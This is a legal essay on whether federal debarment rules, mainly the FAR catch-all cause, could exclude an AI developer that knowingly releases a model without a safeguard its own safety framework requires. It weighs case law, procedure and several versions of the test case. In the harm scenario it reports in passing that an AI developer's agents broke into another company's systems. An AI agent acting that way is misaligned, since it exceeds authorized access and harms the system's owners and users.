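The words "any other cause" could cover only conduct of a kind that paragraphs (a) and (b) do not mention. They could also be read more broadly to include conduct that those paragraphs mention but that does not meet all their requirements, such as bribery without a conviction. Officials have acted on the broader reading, and a federal appeals court has upheld the result. A false public statement about a safeguard could therefore qualify even if nobody has sued over it.

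The FAR does not define "serious" or "compelling". Unlike paragraph (a)(5), the catch-all does not require an offense or a direct effect on present responsibility, and it does not mention honesty. An official could therefore in principle rely on incompetence, or on conduct only indirectly connected to government work.

The FAR does not define "present responsibility" either. David Robbins, a former acting debarring official for the Air Force, objected to this in *Is It Time To Define 'Present Responsibility'?* (The Government Contractor, 2022). The closest thing to a definition is FAR 9.104-1, which lists what a company needs before an agency can award it a contract. The list includes enough money, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and the necessary organization, controls and technical skills. Robbins points out that this list applies to individual awards, not to debarment.

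Other descriptions of responsibility are just as broad. *Principled or Practical Responsibility* (Warnock, 2021) quotes an old court definition under which a responsible bidder needs judgment, skill and integrity as well as money. An administrative judge at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) described responsibility as covering integrity, honesty and the general ability to conduct business lawfully. A developer that ignores its own safety rule may well lack judgment or integrity in these senses. But it may not have broken any law, unless one like SB 53 applies.

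The official must prove the facts by a preponderance of the evidence. In the test case, that means proving what the framework required on the day of the release, that the model was above the threshold, that the filter was missing and that the executives knew. The official must also judge whether those facts are serious enough, and explain that judgment.

The explanation matters more here than for most other causes because the effect on present responsibility is part of the cause itself. Once a cause exists, the contractor must show that it is responsible. An official who merely asserted that breaking a framework affects responsibility would shift that burden to the developer without having established a cause. Robbins warns that this kind of circular finding allows officials to debar for "virtually any conduct."

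### How officials have used the clause

The Congressional Research Service's 2015 overview, *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, calls paragraphs (a)(5) and (c) "catch-all" provisions. It notes that these provisions could make conduct a cause for debarment under the FAR even when a separate statute already provides for exclusion. The overview does not limit paragraph (c) to conduct connected with a government contract.

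Under the Department of Energy's *909.406-2 Causes for debarment*, the catch-all may include fraud or a crime in connection with a private contract, and an inexcusable failure to pay a debt owed to the department. The first example matters for AI developers because it shows an agency treating a company's conduct toward private customers as a reason not to trust it. These examples are not exhaustive, but a company that breaks its own policy has not necessarily done anything similar.

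Officials have also used the clause for alleged crimes that no court had yet ruled on. In 1987 the Defense Logistics Agency debarred the Francis E. Heydt Company, a maker of military clothing. An indicted government employee had told investigators that the company's owner paid him $10,000 and rigged the bids of five suppliers for a contract to make camouflage pants. Neither the owner nor the company had been indicted, so the agency could not use paragraph (a). Judge Ginsburg's 1989 opinion in *Robinson v. Cheney* upheld the debarment, holding that the employee's unsworn statement, which the owner had never denied, was enough to show that the misconduct had probably happened.

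By the same standard, an official might rely on a former engineer's statement that the executives knew the filter was missing. The developer would need to answer that statement in detail. Sacilotto's *A Long Overdue Update* explains that under the 2025 revision, a contractor opposing debarment must identify specific facts that contradict the notice, and general denials are not enough.

Polk (2012) claims in *Debarment Under the "Catch-All" Regulation* that the D.C. Circuit limited the clause to contractors that had committed a crime related to federal procurement, but he does not name the case. He may mean *Robinson*, a D.C. Circuit case involving procurement crimes, but Judge Ginsburg described the agency's burden as proving the "other cause", not a crime. Polk himself says that some officials apply the clause more broadly.

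In other cases, officials have used the catch-all to back up a more specific cause. According to Judge Bruggink's opinion in *IMCO, Inc. v. United States*, an official based a debarment over nine purchase orders on a history of poor performance or, alternatively, on the catch-all, and did not find that the failures were willful. An appeals court upheld the debarment in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Wellham v. Cheney*, Judge Tuttle's 1991 opinion describes a case in which the Defense Logistics Agency cited both willful failure to perform and the catch-all against a supplier that had delivered substandard metal with false certificates. Because both officials had a contract violation to rely on, these cases are little evidence of whether the catch-all would be enough on its own.

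The case closest to a broken promise concerned Ariel Friedler, who founded Symplicity, a software company with federal contracts. In 2014 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to access protected computers without authorization, in order to get information about competitors. The victim was a "non-federal competitor", according to Federal News Network, so the crime was outside government contracting. GSA suspended him and proposed to debar him, citing both (a)(5) and the catch-all.

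Friedler then spent months negotiating with GSA to avoid debarment. According to GSA, he agreed to stay away from Symplicity's offices and its federal business while he was excluded. In August 2015, GSA learned that he was back at the office. In September, it debarred him until May 2019, citing his return and his involvement in federal business as new causes for debarment.

Judge Jackson's 2017 decision in *Friedler v. General Services Administration* set the debarment aside because GSA had not told Friedler about the new causes or let him respond to them. Jackson did not decide whether breaking the promises was serious enough to justify debarment. Friedler may not have broken them, since the independent monitor said he had approved the return to the office.

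GSA was thus willing to treat a broken promise as a cause under the catch-all even though the promise was not a term of a procurement contract. But Friedler had dealt directly with the debarring official, who was deciding whether to trust him. A safety framework is addressed to the public, and a debarring official may never have read it.

None of these debarments rested on a company's breach of its own voluntary policy, and no published decision appears to involve one. An agency may have debarred a company on this ground without the case going to court. That would be hard to discover because, as Robbins notes, debarment decisions are not public.

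### Why a broken framework might qualify

The official could begin with the developer's own assessment of the risk. The company decided in advance that a model with a certain level of capability needed a filter. Its tests showed that the model had reached that level, and its executives released it without the filter anyway. The official would not have to determine how dangerous the model was, because the company had already judged it too dangerous to release without the filter.

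The official would then have to connect this decision to government work. Agencies rely on developers to follow many rules that are hard to check from outside, such as limits on which employees can see an agency's prompts. If executives ignored a rule about biological weapons because it was inconvenient, an agency could reasonably worry that they would also ignore a rule about its data.

Courts defer to an official's assessment of the facts, which would give the official some help here, although less than the clause's open wording might suggest. In *Wellham*, for example, the supplier argued that misconduct from several years earlier did not make him irresponsible now. Judge Tuttle found the agency's conclusion "debatable" but upheld it because it was not arbitrary.

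Courts are less deferential about what the FAR means. In *Caiola v. Carroll* (1988), the D.C. Circuit gave an agency's interpretation of the debarment rules only minimal deference, because several agencies wrote the FAR together and might read it differently. A court would therefore largely decide for itself whether the catch-all can cover a voluntary policy. If it decided that it can, the court would probably defer more to the agency on whether a particular breach was serious enough.

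### A policy nobody had to adopt

The developer could reply that it had promised the government nothing, because no agency asked for the framework, paid for it or mentioned it in a contract. Companies often fall short of their published policies, and agencies continue to buy from them. For example, an airline that misses its own target for cutting emissions can still be a reliable carrier for federal employees.

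The catch-all does not require a duty to the government, as the Energy Department's example of fraud in a private contract shows. But because that example involves fraud, it doesn't show that lawful conduct can be a cause for debarment. The official's better answer to the airline comparison is that missing a target differs from knowingly removing a protection against mass death.

The developer could also have removed the filter requirement from its framework that morning and released the same model in the afternoon, putting the public in exactly the same danger. On this view, the official would be excluding the company for not changing its framework before the release.

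A good reply is that properly amending a framework takes more than editing it. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires board approval and publication. An agency that saw such a change could stop using the model or ask the developer to restore the filter. A developer that removes the filter but leaves the old promise on its website denies its customers that choice.

With this reply, however, the cause for debarment becomes that the company misled the people who relied on the framework, not that it released a dangerous model. If the official's concern is the danger, the framework is only evidence that the company understood it, and the official would have to explain why a developer that amended its framework before the release, or never had one, should be treated differently. If there was deception, the official would probably do better to concentrate on that.

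### What the listed causes suggest

The developer could also argue from the rest of section 9.406-2 that the catch-all does not cover everything the government considers serious. If it did, the drafters would have had less reason to name particular laws and to define some causes, such as unfair trade practices, very narrowly. The recent addition of a cause for violating the clause on DEI discrimination would also have been less necessary.

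Congress has sometimes made exclusions even narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company convicted under certain provisions of the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act loses eligibility for federal contracts only at the facility where the violation occurred, and only until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has corrected the problem. It would be strange if a company convicted of a pollution crime lost contracts at one plant while an AI developer lost all new federal work for breaking a policy that no law required.

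But specific causes are useful even if the catch-all is broad, because they spare the official from proving that the conduct was serious and affected responsibility. Also, the pollution exclusions are mandatory and meant as punishment, while debarment under the FAR is discretionary and protective. An official can still use the FAR against the same company for the same conduct, and can limit that debarment to one division.

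The listed causes, which range from bribery to unpaid taxes to drugs in the workplace, are also so varied that it is hard to infer a limit from them. But each involves a breach of some legal duty, and a purely voluntary framework creates no such duty. This seems to me the best textual argument for the developer.

The argument is much weaker if SB 53 covers the developer, because following the framework is then a legal duty. The catch-all requires no court judgment, so the official could try to prove the state violation without waiting for California to sue. The developer would object that only the state attorney general can enforce the duty and that a federal purchasing official should not decide a new question of California law. This objection has some force if it is unclear which document the law covers or what it requires, but less if the developer's SB 53 framework plainly promises the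 filter and the developer's records show that there was none.

### Fair notice

A developer could also argue that it had no warning that breaking a voluntary policy might lead to debarment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit found in *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964) that an agency had acted unlawfully by debarring a company without regulations that authorized debarment for the alleged offenses and set standards for it. The FAR now contains debarment regulations, but the catch-all gives companies little indication of which offenses it covers.

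Robbins thinks the clause may be open to challenge on two grounds. One is that it is unconstitutionally vague, because an ordinary person could not tell what it prohibits and officials have no explicit standard to apply. The other comes from *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), in which the D.C. Circuit held that an agency cannot reject something under a standard it refuses to define, and told the Food and Drug Administration to explain "significant scientific agreement", its test for health claims on dietary supplements. Robbins argues in *The Government Contractor* that the catch-all would probably fail for the same reason.

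The contractor in *Robinson* also argued that the present-responsibility standard was unconstitutionally vague, both in general and as applied to the company. It lost when the D.C. Circuit upheld the lower court's decision "in all respects". But a developer that broke a voluntary framework it was free to rewrite has a better claim that it had no warning than a company accused of bribing an official, which can hardly claim that it did not know bribery was wrong.

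An agency could fix most of this problem in advance by publishing examples of what it considers serious, as the Energy Department has, and including the knowing breach of a published safety framework among them. Asking the developer by letter to restore the filter would also help, but it would not provide notice for the period before the letter arrived.

The official must also give proper notice of the charges. *Friedler* suggests that if the notice of proposed debarment mentioned only the missing filter, and the official later found that the developer had lied about it, the official could not cite the lie in the final decision without letting the developer respond.

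### Political use

An administration that wants to exclude a company for other reasons could use an open-ended clause as a pretext. Frameworks are long, and most developers have probably fallen short of theirs somewhere, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations, so an official could find a violation to cite. The worry is realistic because in 2026 the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a quarrel over contract terms.

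Selective enforcement would be hard to challenge. Agencies judge risk differently, and a contractor generally cannot sue over an official's decision not to debar a competitor, according to the Congressional Research Service. If two developers omitted the same filter and an official proposed to debar only the one whose chief executive had criticized the president, that developer would have to challenge its own exclusion.

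The developer would have some good arguments. Agencies may not use debarment as punishment, and the appeals court in *IMCO* indicated that the result might have been different if the agency had been trying to punish the contractor. The developer could also point to what agencies did after they learned of the breach. In *Lion Raisins v. United States* (2001), the Department of Agriculture investigated a company for falsifying raisin certificates, awarded it five more contracts, and then suspended it. A court found the suspension arbitrary because the department had known about the conduct each time it found the company to be a responsible contractor. Some commentators have strongly criticized that decision, and courts have differed over whether to follow it. Still, an agency that knew about the missing filter for a year and objected only after a political dispute would need a good explanation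 for why it had not acted sooner.

A free-speech claim would be less certain. Judge Hatchett (1992), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, rejected a debarred bank's claim that a farm-lending agency had violated its First Amendment rights. A developer could get a different result if it had strong evidence that the official was retaliating against it for something it said.

*Debarment and Suspension from Federal Programs* (1995), a study for the Administrative Conference, examined complaints that agencies were imposing debarments punitively. It acknowledged that agencies did not apply all the rules uniformly but concluded that on balance the rules were fair and reasonable. That conclusion is more reassuring about routine cases, such as a small supplier that delivered defective parts, than about a fight between the White House and one of the few leading AI companies, which would be unusual under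 any system.

The risk of political use is a reason to require a grave and well-documented breach, because an official who can debar developers for trivial lapses can debar almost any of them. That risk does not show that a broken framework can never be a cause.

### Whether debarment would reward vague frameworks

If a developer can lose its federal contracts for breaking a specific promise, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer specific promises. It might replace "We will apply a biological weapons filter to every model above this threshold" with "we will apply appropriate safeguards". The developer with the clearest framework would face the most risk, and a developer could avoid that risk entirely by having no framework. Developers might also test less, since executives cannot knowingly ignore a worrying test result they never see.

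Laws that require a framework solve part of this problem. A large developer cannot avoid debarment by withdrawing its framework if California, New York or Illinois requires it to have one. SB 53's disclosure rules also make it harder to quietly weaken a framework or skip testing.

These laws do much less to prevent vague wording. California lets developers set their own thresholds and safeguards. New York requires more detail, but a regulator would still have to decide how much is enough. SB 53 does not require companies below its revenue threshold to publish a framework.

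An official could reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks by considering what the company knew as well as what its framework said. If the company's tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it released the model without any protections, the phrase "appropriate safeguards" would be a weak defense. An official could also count a specific framework in a company's favor when deciding whether to exclude it.

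State penalties and consumer lawsuits already give developers a reason to write their frameworks cautiously, and an untested cause for debarment probably adds little to that for now. The added incentive would grow if officials started to debar companies for breaking their frameworks, especially in minor ways.

### Five versions of the test case

Whether the catch-all applies depends heavily on the facts. The versions of the test case below start with a less culpable developer and add one fact at a time. None includes a contract term requiring the filter or a court judgment.

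**Negligence.** Engineers incorrectly install the filter that the framework requires, nobody checks it, and the executives release the model believing the filter works. The catch-all is not limited to dishonesty, and *IMCO* involved poor performance with no finding of willfulness. But the debarring official in *IMCO* had nine purchase orders to consider, all for goods the government had bought. One mistake in a public product is weak evidence of whether a company can do its federal work.

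The official would also struggle to blame the executives personally. In *Caiola*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the debarment of two company officers because the evidence did not justify holding them responsible for the company's crimes. If the developer fixed the filter as soon as it found the mistake, its present responsibility would hardly be in doubt. Cohen Seglias' *Government Contracting Database* describes the main consideration as a contractor's "present and likely future responsibility", not past misconduct alone. The catch-all would be plausible only for extreme or repeated carelessness, such as a company releasing five dangerous models without once checking its filters.

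**Knowledge.** The executives know that the filter is missing but release the model anyway, and they make no statement about it. In this basic test case, the official can now argue that the company deliberately disregarded a protection it considered necessary.

Even so, I doubt that this is enough by itself if the framework is purely voluntary. The developer broke no legal duty, told no new lie and could have amended the policy. The official would be asking a court to accept a new use of the clause in a case where all of the developer's main objections apply. The case for debarment is stronger if SB 53 required the developer to follow the framework, because its executives then knowingly broke the law, or at least took a serious risk of doing so. It is also stronger if agencies use the same unfiltered model.

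**Concealment.** The catch-all becomes plausible if the executives also approve a safety report falsely stating that the filter is in place. The FAR already lists making false statements as a cause for debarment, but paragraph (a)(3) requires a conviction or civil judgment. *Robinson* supports using the catch-all for a listed kind of misconduct before any court has ruled on it.

Lying also undercuts several of the developer's objections. The developer's freedom to amend the framework does not matter, because no policy permitted it to publish a false report. It cannot seriously claim that it did not know lying was wrong. The lie is also more closely connected to government work, because agencies rely partly on what developers publish when deciding which models to buy and how to use them.

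The developer could still argue that the drafters required a court ruling for false statements and that the official should not use the catch-all to avoid that requirement. It could add that *Robinson* involved bribing a federal employee, a much more direct threat to government purchasing than a false statement in a public report. A court might accept these arguments if the statement was ambiguous or minor, but a deliberate lie about a biological weapons safeguard seems serious enough to overcome them.

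Suppose that before signing a contract, an agency asks whether the filter will be on every model the developer releases, and one of the developer's vice presidents writes back that it will. The contract does not mention the filter, so releasing a model without it does not violate the contract, but the developer has given the government a specific assurance that the agency asked for.

The official no longer has to argue that a lie to the public predicts how the company will treat the government, because the company has now deceived the government too. *Friedler* shows that GSA has used the catch-all for broken promises of this kind, although the debarment in that case failed for lack of notice. The Department of Energy goes further by listing as a separate cause the failure to observe a voluntary exclusion, which is a company's agreement to stay out of federal work for a time.

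The official would need to show exactly what the developer promised, and an emailed assurance that "we take biosecurity very seriously" would not be enough. If the agency heard about the missing filter and kept placing orders, the developer could argue that the agency had never cared about the answer.

**Harm to government systems.** Suppose the missing safeguard is one that stops a model from attacking computer networks, and someone uses the public model to break into an agency's systems and steal personnel records. This is plausible, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Together with the lie and the broken assurance, the theft would give the official a strong case, because debarment exists to protect the government and the conduct has already harmed it.

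The catch-all does not require harm, so an official could debar a developer before any attack if the earlier facts were strong enough. Harm also cannot make up for weak evidence of fault. If the safeguard failed through an honest mistake and the same break-in followed, the damage would be just as bad, but the incident would be much weaker evidence that the government cannot trust the developer.

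## From a cause to a debarment decision

Proving a cause permits an official to debar the developer but does not require it. The official still has to follow the FAR's procedure and decide whether the government needs protection from the developer now. That decision depends heavily on what the developer did after it released the model.

### Referral and notice

A case usually starts with a referral. The FAR requires agencies to have procedures for promptly reporting, investigating and referring suitable matters to the debarring official. In the test case, a contracting officer might refer the developer after noticing that the model answered questions the promised filter should have blocked.

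The official can begin with a pre-notice letter, though the FAR does not require one. A letter makes sense for a missing filter because the developer can quickly answer whether the filter was on. If the developer sends logs showing that it was, the official can close the matter before the developer loses any contracts. If the developer admits that the filter was missing, the official learns early how seriously it takes the problem.

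The formal case begins with the notice of proposed debarment. In its response, the developer must identify its affiliates, any similar action by a federal, state or local agency, and every criminal or civil proceeding arising from the same facts. If California had sued over the missing filter, the developer would have to report the lawsuit even if the notice did not mention it. If the developer left it out, it could face further action.

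The agency does not have to send its evidence with the notice. A commenter asked the FAR Council to require this in its January 2025 revision of the rules, but the Council left the matter to each agency (final rule, Federal Register, 2025). A developer may therefore have to answer an engineer's accusation without having read the engineer's statement.

### Why a proposal excludes the company at once

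The proposal itself excludes the developer from new federal work, so even a simple case could keep it out for two and a half months before the official decides. The developer has 30 days to respond, and if nobody disputes the facts, the official normally has up to 45 more days to decide.

Most commenters on the 2025 rule wanted to end this immediate effect. One called the word "proposed" misleading because the debarment is already imposed. The commenters argued that an official who needed to exclude a company immediately could suspend it, and that a company whose risk did not justify suspension should stay eligible while it responded. They thought the immediate effect was especially unfair when no court had ruled and the parties disputed the facts.

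The Council kept the rule. Besides citing the differences between contracts and grants, it said the rule had long protected taxpayers and that it did not believe officials were overusing it. It also pointed to pre-notice letters, which the revised FAR formally recognizes, as an alternative to immediate exclusion.

That alternative helps a developer only if the official chooses to use it. As the commenters pointed out, an official must determine that immediate action is necessary before suspending a company, but a proposed debarment excludes the company without that finding. If the developer had already restored its filter, it would be hard to explain why the government needed protection before hearing the company's response.

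### Suspension

The official needs only adequate evidence of a cause to suspend the developer during an investigation or legal proceeding. The developer can respond only after the suspension has begun. The official should consider how serious the conduct was but does not have to consider remedial steps, such as restoring the filter.

The causes for suspension include false statements and a catch-all, but not serious violation of a contract. If the developer's only violation were leaving out a filter that its contract required, the official would have to suspend it under the catch-all or propose debarment. The immediate effect of proposing debarment therefore matters most in contract cases, where suspension is a less certain substitute than the commenters suggested.

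A suspended company can usually get a hearing on disputed facts. But the agency may refuse one if it concludes, on advice from the Justice Department or another prosecuting office, that a hearing would harm the government's interests in a related case. The developer might then remain suspended for months without being able to question the engineer who accused it.

The official must end a suspension after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, or after 18 months if a prosecutor has asked for more time. The FAR defines legal proceedings as criminal cases and civil court cases to which "the Government" is a party. "The Government" appears to mean the federal government, so a lawsuit by California under SB 53 probably would not extend the suspension past the deadline. The official would then have to propose debarment or let the developer compete for contracts again.

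### Disputed facts and the decision

The developer might admit that the filter was missing but deny that its executives knew. If it submitted a message in which the safety team told the executives that the filter was ready, that would probably create a genuine dispute about an important fact. The developer could then appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses, unless the case rests on a conviction or civil judgment.

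The debarring official can ask another official to find the facts, and may reject those findings only if they are arbitrary or clearly wrong. The FAR sets no deadline for this stage, and the developer remains excluded throughout. A developer with a good defense might therefore settle to avoid several months of exclusion while proving it.

If the official debars the developer, the period must fit the seriousness of the cause and account for any time the developer has already spent suspended. The official can later extend the debarment to protect the government, but not solely because of the original facts. The developer can ask the official to shorten it, for example after a genuine change in ownership or management.

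The official can also debar individuals. One commenter on the 2025 rule said that most suspensions and debarments appear to be against people, not organizations. Under FAR 9.406-5, the official may attribute a company's seriously improper conduct to an officer who took part in it or had reason to know about it. The official could therefore debar the executives who approved the release and leave the company eligible. This would work better if they had left the company, because if one of them still controlled it, the official could treat it as that person's affiliate and propose to debar it too.

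### What the developer has to show

Once a cause exists, the developer has the burden of demonstrating, "to the satisfaction of" the official, that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official does not have to prove that the developer would break another promise, so the developer loses if the evidence about its future conduct is evenly balanced.

The developer has to meet this burden without a definition of present responsibility. A commenter asked for one while the Council was preparing the 2025 rule. According to the Federal Register, the Council cited a 1987 notice that had concluded a definition was unnecessary, and it passed the suggestion to the interagency committee on debarment.

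FAR 9.406-1(a) instead lists 16 factors, followed by a general one for anything else that deserves consideration. No single factor is necessarily decisive.

The official should consider whether the company had effective standards of conduct and internal controls at the time of the misconduct, or adopted them before any government investigation. A safety framework can count in the company's favor. Suppose the framework requires a safety officer to approve each release and gives staff a way to report violations. If a product manager bypassed the safety officer, but a colleague's report led the company to withdraw the model two days later, the framework would have largely worked as intended.

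The same framework counts against the developer if its executives ignored it. They cannot easily claim that they overlooked the danger, because their own rule specified what to do when a model crossed the threshold. It is also hard to call a control effective if it restrains engineers but not the people who approve releases. The credit the framework deserves therefore depends largely on who broke it and whether anyone had the power to stop them.

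Another factor is whether the developer reported the problem to "the appropriate Government agency" in a timely manner. A blog post might not count. If agencies were using the unfiltered model, the developer should tell them directly. If the developer released the model only to the public, the appropriate agency is less obvious, but writing to its main federal customers would at least show that it was not hiding anything.

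The official also considers whether the developer fully investigated what happened and shared the results. A frank report might help California or the developer's shareholders sue, but a short summary that left out who approved the release would do little to reassure the official.

Remedial measures include new controls, training and discipline for the people responsible. A developer may need only days to restore a filter, but showing that its executives will obey the framework next time takes longer, and it may not be able to prove this until it has another dangerous model ready for release. Discipline is also difficult if the person responsible is a founder who controls the board.

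A history of wrongdoing counts against a company, as does actual or potential harm. The official can therefore consider the harm that could have resulted even if nobody misused the model, and the developer's own risk threshold is good evidence of that harm. If a company publicly reports that it finished an evaluation three days late, the official could cite this as a past lapse, but the report is better evidence of a working control than of a pattern of misconduct. Counting it against the company would discourage other developers from reporting their own lapses.

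Finally, the official asks how pervasive the wrongdoing was, what positions the people involved held and whether the company's principals tolerated it. These factors weigh against the developer in every version of the test case, because its executives knowingly approved the release. At most, the developer can show that the rest of the company, including the board, did not accept what the executives had done.

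### The test case with disclosure and with concealment

Suppose the executives release the model on June 1 and a safety engineer tells the board on June 4. The next day, the board withdraws the model and informs every agency that uses it. It dismisses the executives who approved the release and hires an outside law firm to investigate. In July, the company gives the firm's full report to the debarring official. By then it has restored the filter and given the power to block any release to a safety officer who reports to the board.

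Suppose instead that the executives tell the engineer to drop the matter, and they publish a report stating that the filter is in place. An agency learns the truth eight months later from a leaked email. The company denies it at first, restores the filter only after receiving a notice of proposed debarment, and keeps the same executives.

| Factor | Disclosure and repair | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
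| Internal controls | Failed to stop the release, but the engineer's report reached the board | Executives overrode them and silenced the engineer |
| Disclosure | The company told agencies after four days | An agency found out from a leak after eight months |
| Investigation | Outside investigation, with the full report shared | Initial denial |
| Remedial measures | Filter restored, executives dismissed, release process changed | Filter restored after the notice, nobody disciplined |
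| Duration | Four days | Eight months, with a false report |
| Role of principals | Executives responsible, but the board acted against them | Executives responsible and still in charge |

In the version with disclosure, debarment would be hard to justify as protection, even if the official had a valid cause. The people who made the decision are gone, and a new control addresses how they made it. The official might still worry that the board acted only because one engineer spoke up, and might want the company to promise to keep the new control.

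In the version with concealment, the developer would struggle to meet its burden. The filter is back, but the executives who lied about it still decide what the company tells its customers. If an agency asked them next year whether its data was secure, it would have little reason to believe the answer.

The developer could still improve its position by replacing those executives before the official decided. One FAR factor covers only controls that a company had in place before a government investigation, but the factors on remedial measures and new procedures have no such deadline. The official must also decide whether debarment is in the government's interest. If several agencies had built their work around the developer's model, they might press for a solution that let them keep buying it.

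### How an agreement can make the framework binding

An administrative agreement resolves an actual or potential debarment case without a final decision to debar. The FAR does not specify what the agreement must contain. In the test case, the developer might promise to keep the filter for three years on every model above the threshold, get the official's consent before weakening it, and pay for an outside monitor with access to its test results.

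The developer would then owe the government a duty that, unless a law like SB 53 applied, it had previously owed nobody. It could still rewrite its public framework, but that would not change the agreement. To be useful, the agreement would need to state the safeguard precisely. If it only required the developer to "follow its safety framework", the developer could weaken the framework and still comply.

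If the developer broke the agreement, the official would still need a listed cause and would have to send a new notice. GSA lost the *Friedler* case because it didn't send one. But breaking a written promise to the debarring official would support the catch-all far better than breaking a promise made only to the public. An earlier agreement over similar conduct is also a factor the official should consider in a later case.

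The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from federal contracting in 2012, two years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and reached an administrative agreement with it in 2014. The case shows that agencies will exclude even a very large company and then let it return under an agreement. It is weaker precedent for excluding a developer over a missing filter, because the disaster killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill, while the risk in the test case has not yet led to harm.

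The official must enter these agreements in a government database of contractor information within three working days, and most of the database's contents become public after a short waiting period. According to the Federal Register, a commenter asked for an exception for contractors that had approached the government on their own initiative, but the Council said the statute allowed none. A developer can ask the government to withhold information that is exempt from disclosure, and might want to if the agreement described weaknesses in the developer's biological safeguards.

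The Council said that an agreement restricting the government's ability to seek suspension or debarment prevents it from pursuing those remedies on the same facts. An official who signed such an agreement before learning that the executives had lied might therefore face a dispute over whether the lie was among the facts it settled.

A developer that is already excluded has little bargaining power. An official could use that to demand concessions unrelated to the missing filter, such as dropping usage restrictions that the administration dislikes. The developer could object that such a demand punishes it or serves another policy instead of protecting the government, but if it was losing contracts every week, it might agree anyway.

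### Court review

A debarred developer can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agency decisions. The court considers whether the decision was arbitrary and whether the agency followed the required procedure, but does not decide for itself whether the developer is trustworthy.

Contractors have won such cases because of inadequate notice in *Friedler*, weak evidence against individual officers in *Caiola*, and the agency's earlier decisions in *Lion Raisins*.

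If the developer had promptly disclosed and fixed the breach, its best argument would be that the official ignored evidence of its present responsibility. A decision that described the missing filter at length but never mentioned the dismissed executives or the new release process would look like punishment for past conduct. If the developer had concealed the breach, it would have weaker arguments about the factors and would probably focus on contesting whether the official had a valid cause, especially if the official had relied on the catch-all.

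Filing a lawsuit does not by itself lift the exclusion, and a developer that wins may get only a new decision from the agency. If the court finds that the notice was defective, for instance, the agency may be able to send a corrected one and start again. A win 18 months into a three-year debarment might come too late to save much of the company's federal business.

### When the president comments on a case

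On July 19, 2026, President Trump wrote in a social media post about the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, "I hereby order Federal Suspension and Debarment Officials to review this conduct", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump calls for review related to scientific manual used by judges*. The Academies are a nonprofit whose scientific advice agencies rely on. Trump objected to a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges, which the Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency.

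Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, reports that Republican attorneys general from 27 states objected to the chapter in January. The Federal Judicial Center then dropped it from the online version, but Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to remove it from the Academies' website. In May, 11 Republican lawmakers said the White House should investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies. When someone called for an end to the Academies' contracts, White House budget director Russell Vought replied, "On it", according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy news*.

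A document from the Nebraska Attorney General's Office contains an accusation that resembles the test case. It alleges that problems with the chapter violated "statutory duties, grant terms, and/or public commitments" of the organizations involved. Including public commitments in that list treats an organization's promises as a standard the government can hold it to, as an official would do with a safety framework. The document does not show that breaking a public commitment is a cause for debarment, but it shows how critics might use a developer's public commitments against it.

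Trump's post called the Academies' climate manuals fraudulent but did not cite a cause under the FAR, as a notice of proposed debarment must. MyJoyOnline noted that it was unclear what "conduct" he meant. Weiss wrote in *Trump demands review of scientific manual used by federal judges* that it was also unclear whether he had formally ordered a review. No formal notice to the Academies appears to have become public.

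The threat may have worked anyway. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that the Academy reversed its position less than three weeks after the post. The Academy took the chapter down during an independent review. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* says that the review is about how the Academy produced the chapter, "not about the validity of climate science". The Academy had also changed presidents since its earlier refusal, so the threat may not have been the only reason. Still, a developer with large federal contracts could face similar pressure to change a framework or a product before any official had examined the evidence.

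David Robbins, the former Air Force debarring official, said that "it gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion" (Federal News Network, *A dispute involving the National Academies*, 2026). The FAR makes the debarring official responsible for the decision and requires the official to base it on the administrative record. If the president has already announced that a company is guilty, the company can argue that the official never really considered its response.

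In the test case, timing would matter a lot. Suppose the official sends a detailed notice in March, citing the test results and the leaked email, and the president attacks the developer in April. The official could show that the evidence and reasoning came before the attack. If the president attacked first and the official sent a vague notice two days later, a court would have much more reason to suspect that the official was carrying out an order.

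The developer would want to start building its own record on the day of the president's comment. *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026) uses the National Academies dispute as a case study in how to do this, because the target's first steps can affect both the agency's response and any later lawsuit. For the developer, this would mean preserving the release records, documenting its repairs and sending evidence on each relevant factor to the debarring official without waiting for a notice.

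A developer could also claim retaliation if it had criticized the president. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the order on DEI discrimination by contractors, but observed that enforcing it over conduct or speech outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation". This was only an observation, and the case did not involve debarment. The judge's remark would help a developer that could show the official was responding to its criticism, but would help much less if the official was responding to a dangerous release and a false safety report.

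The government may also be able to exclude a developer without using the debarment rules. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the D.C. Circuit has backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, relying on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That ruling does not change the causes or procedures in FAR subpart 9.4. But if an administration can plausibly describe a developer as a supply chain risk, it may not need to prove that the developer broke its safety framework.
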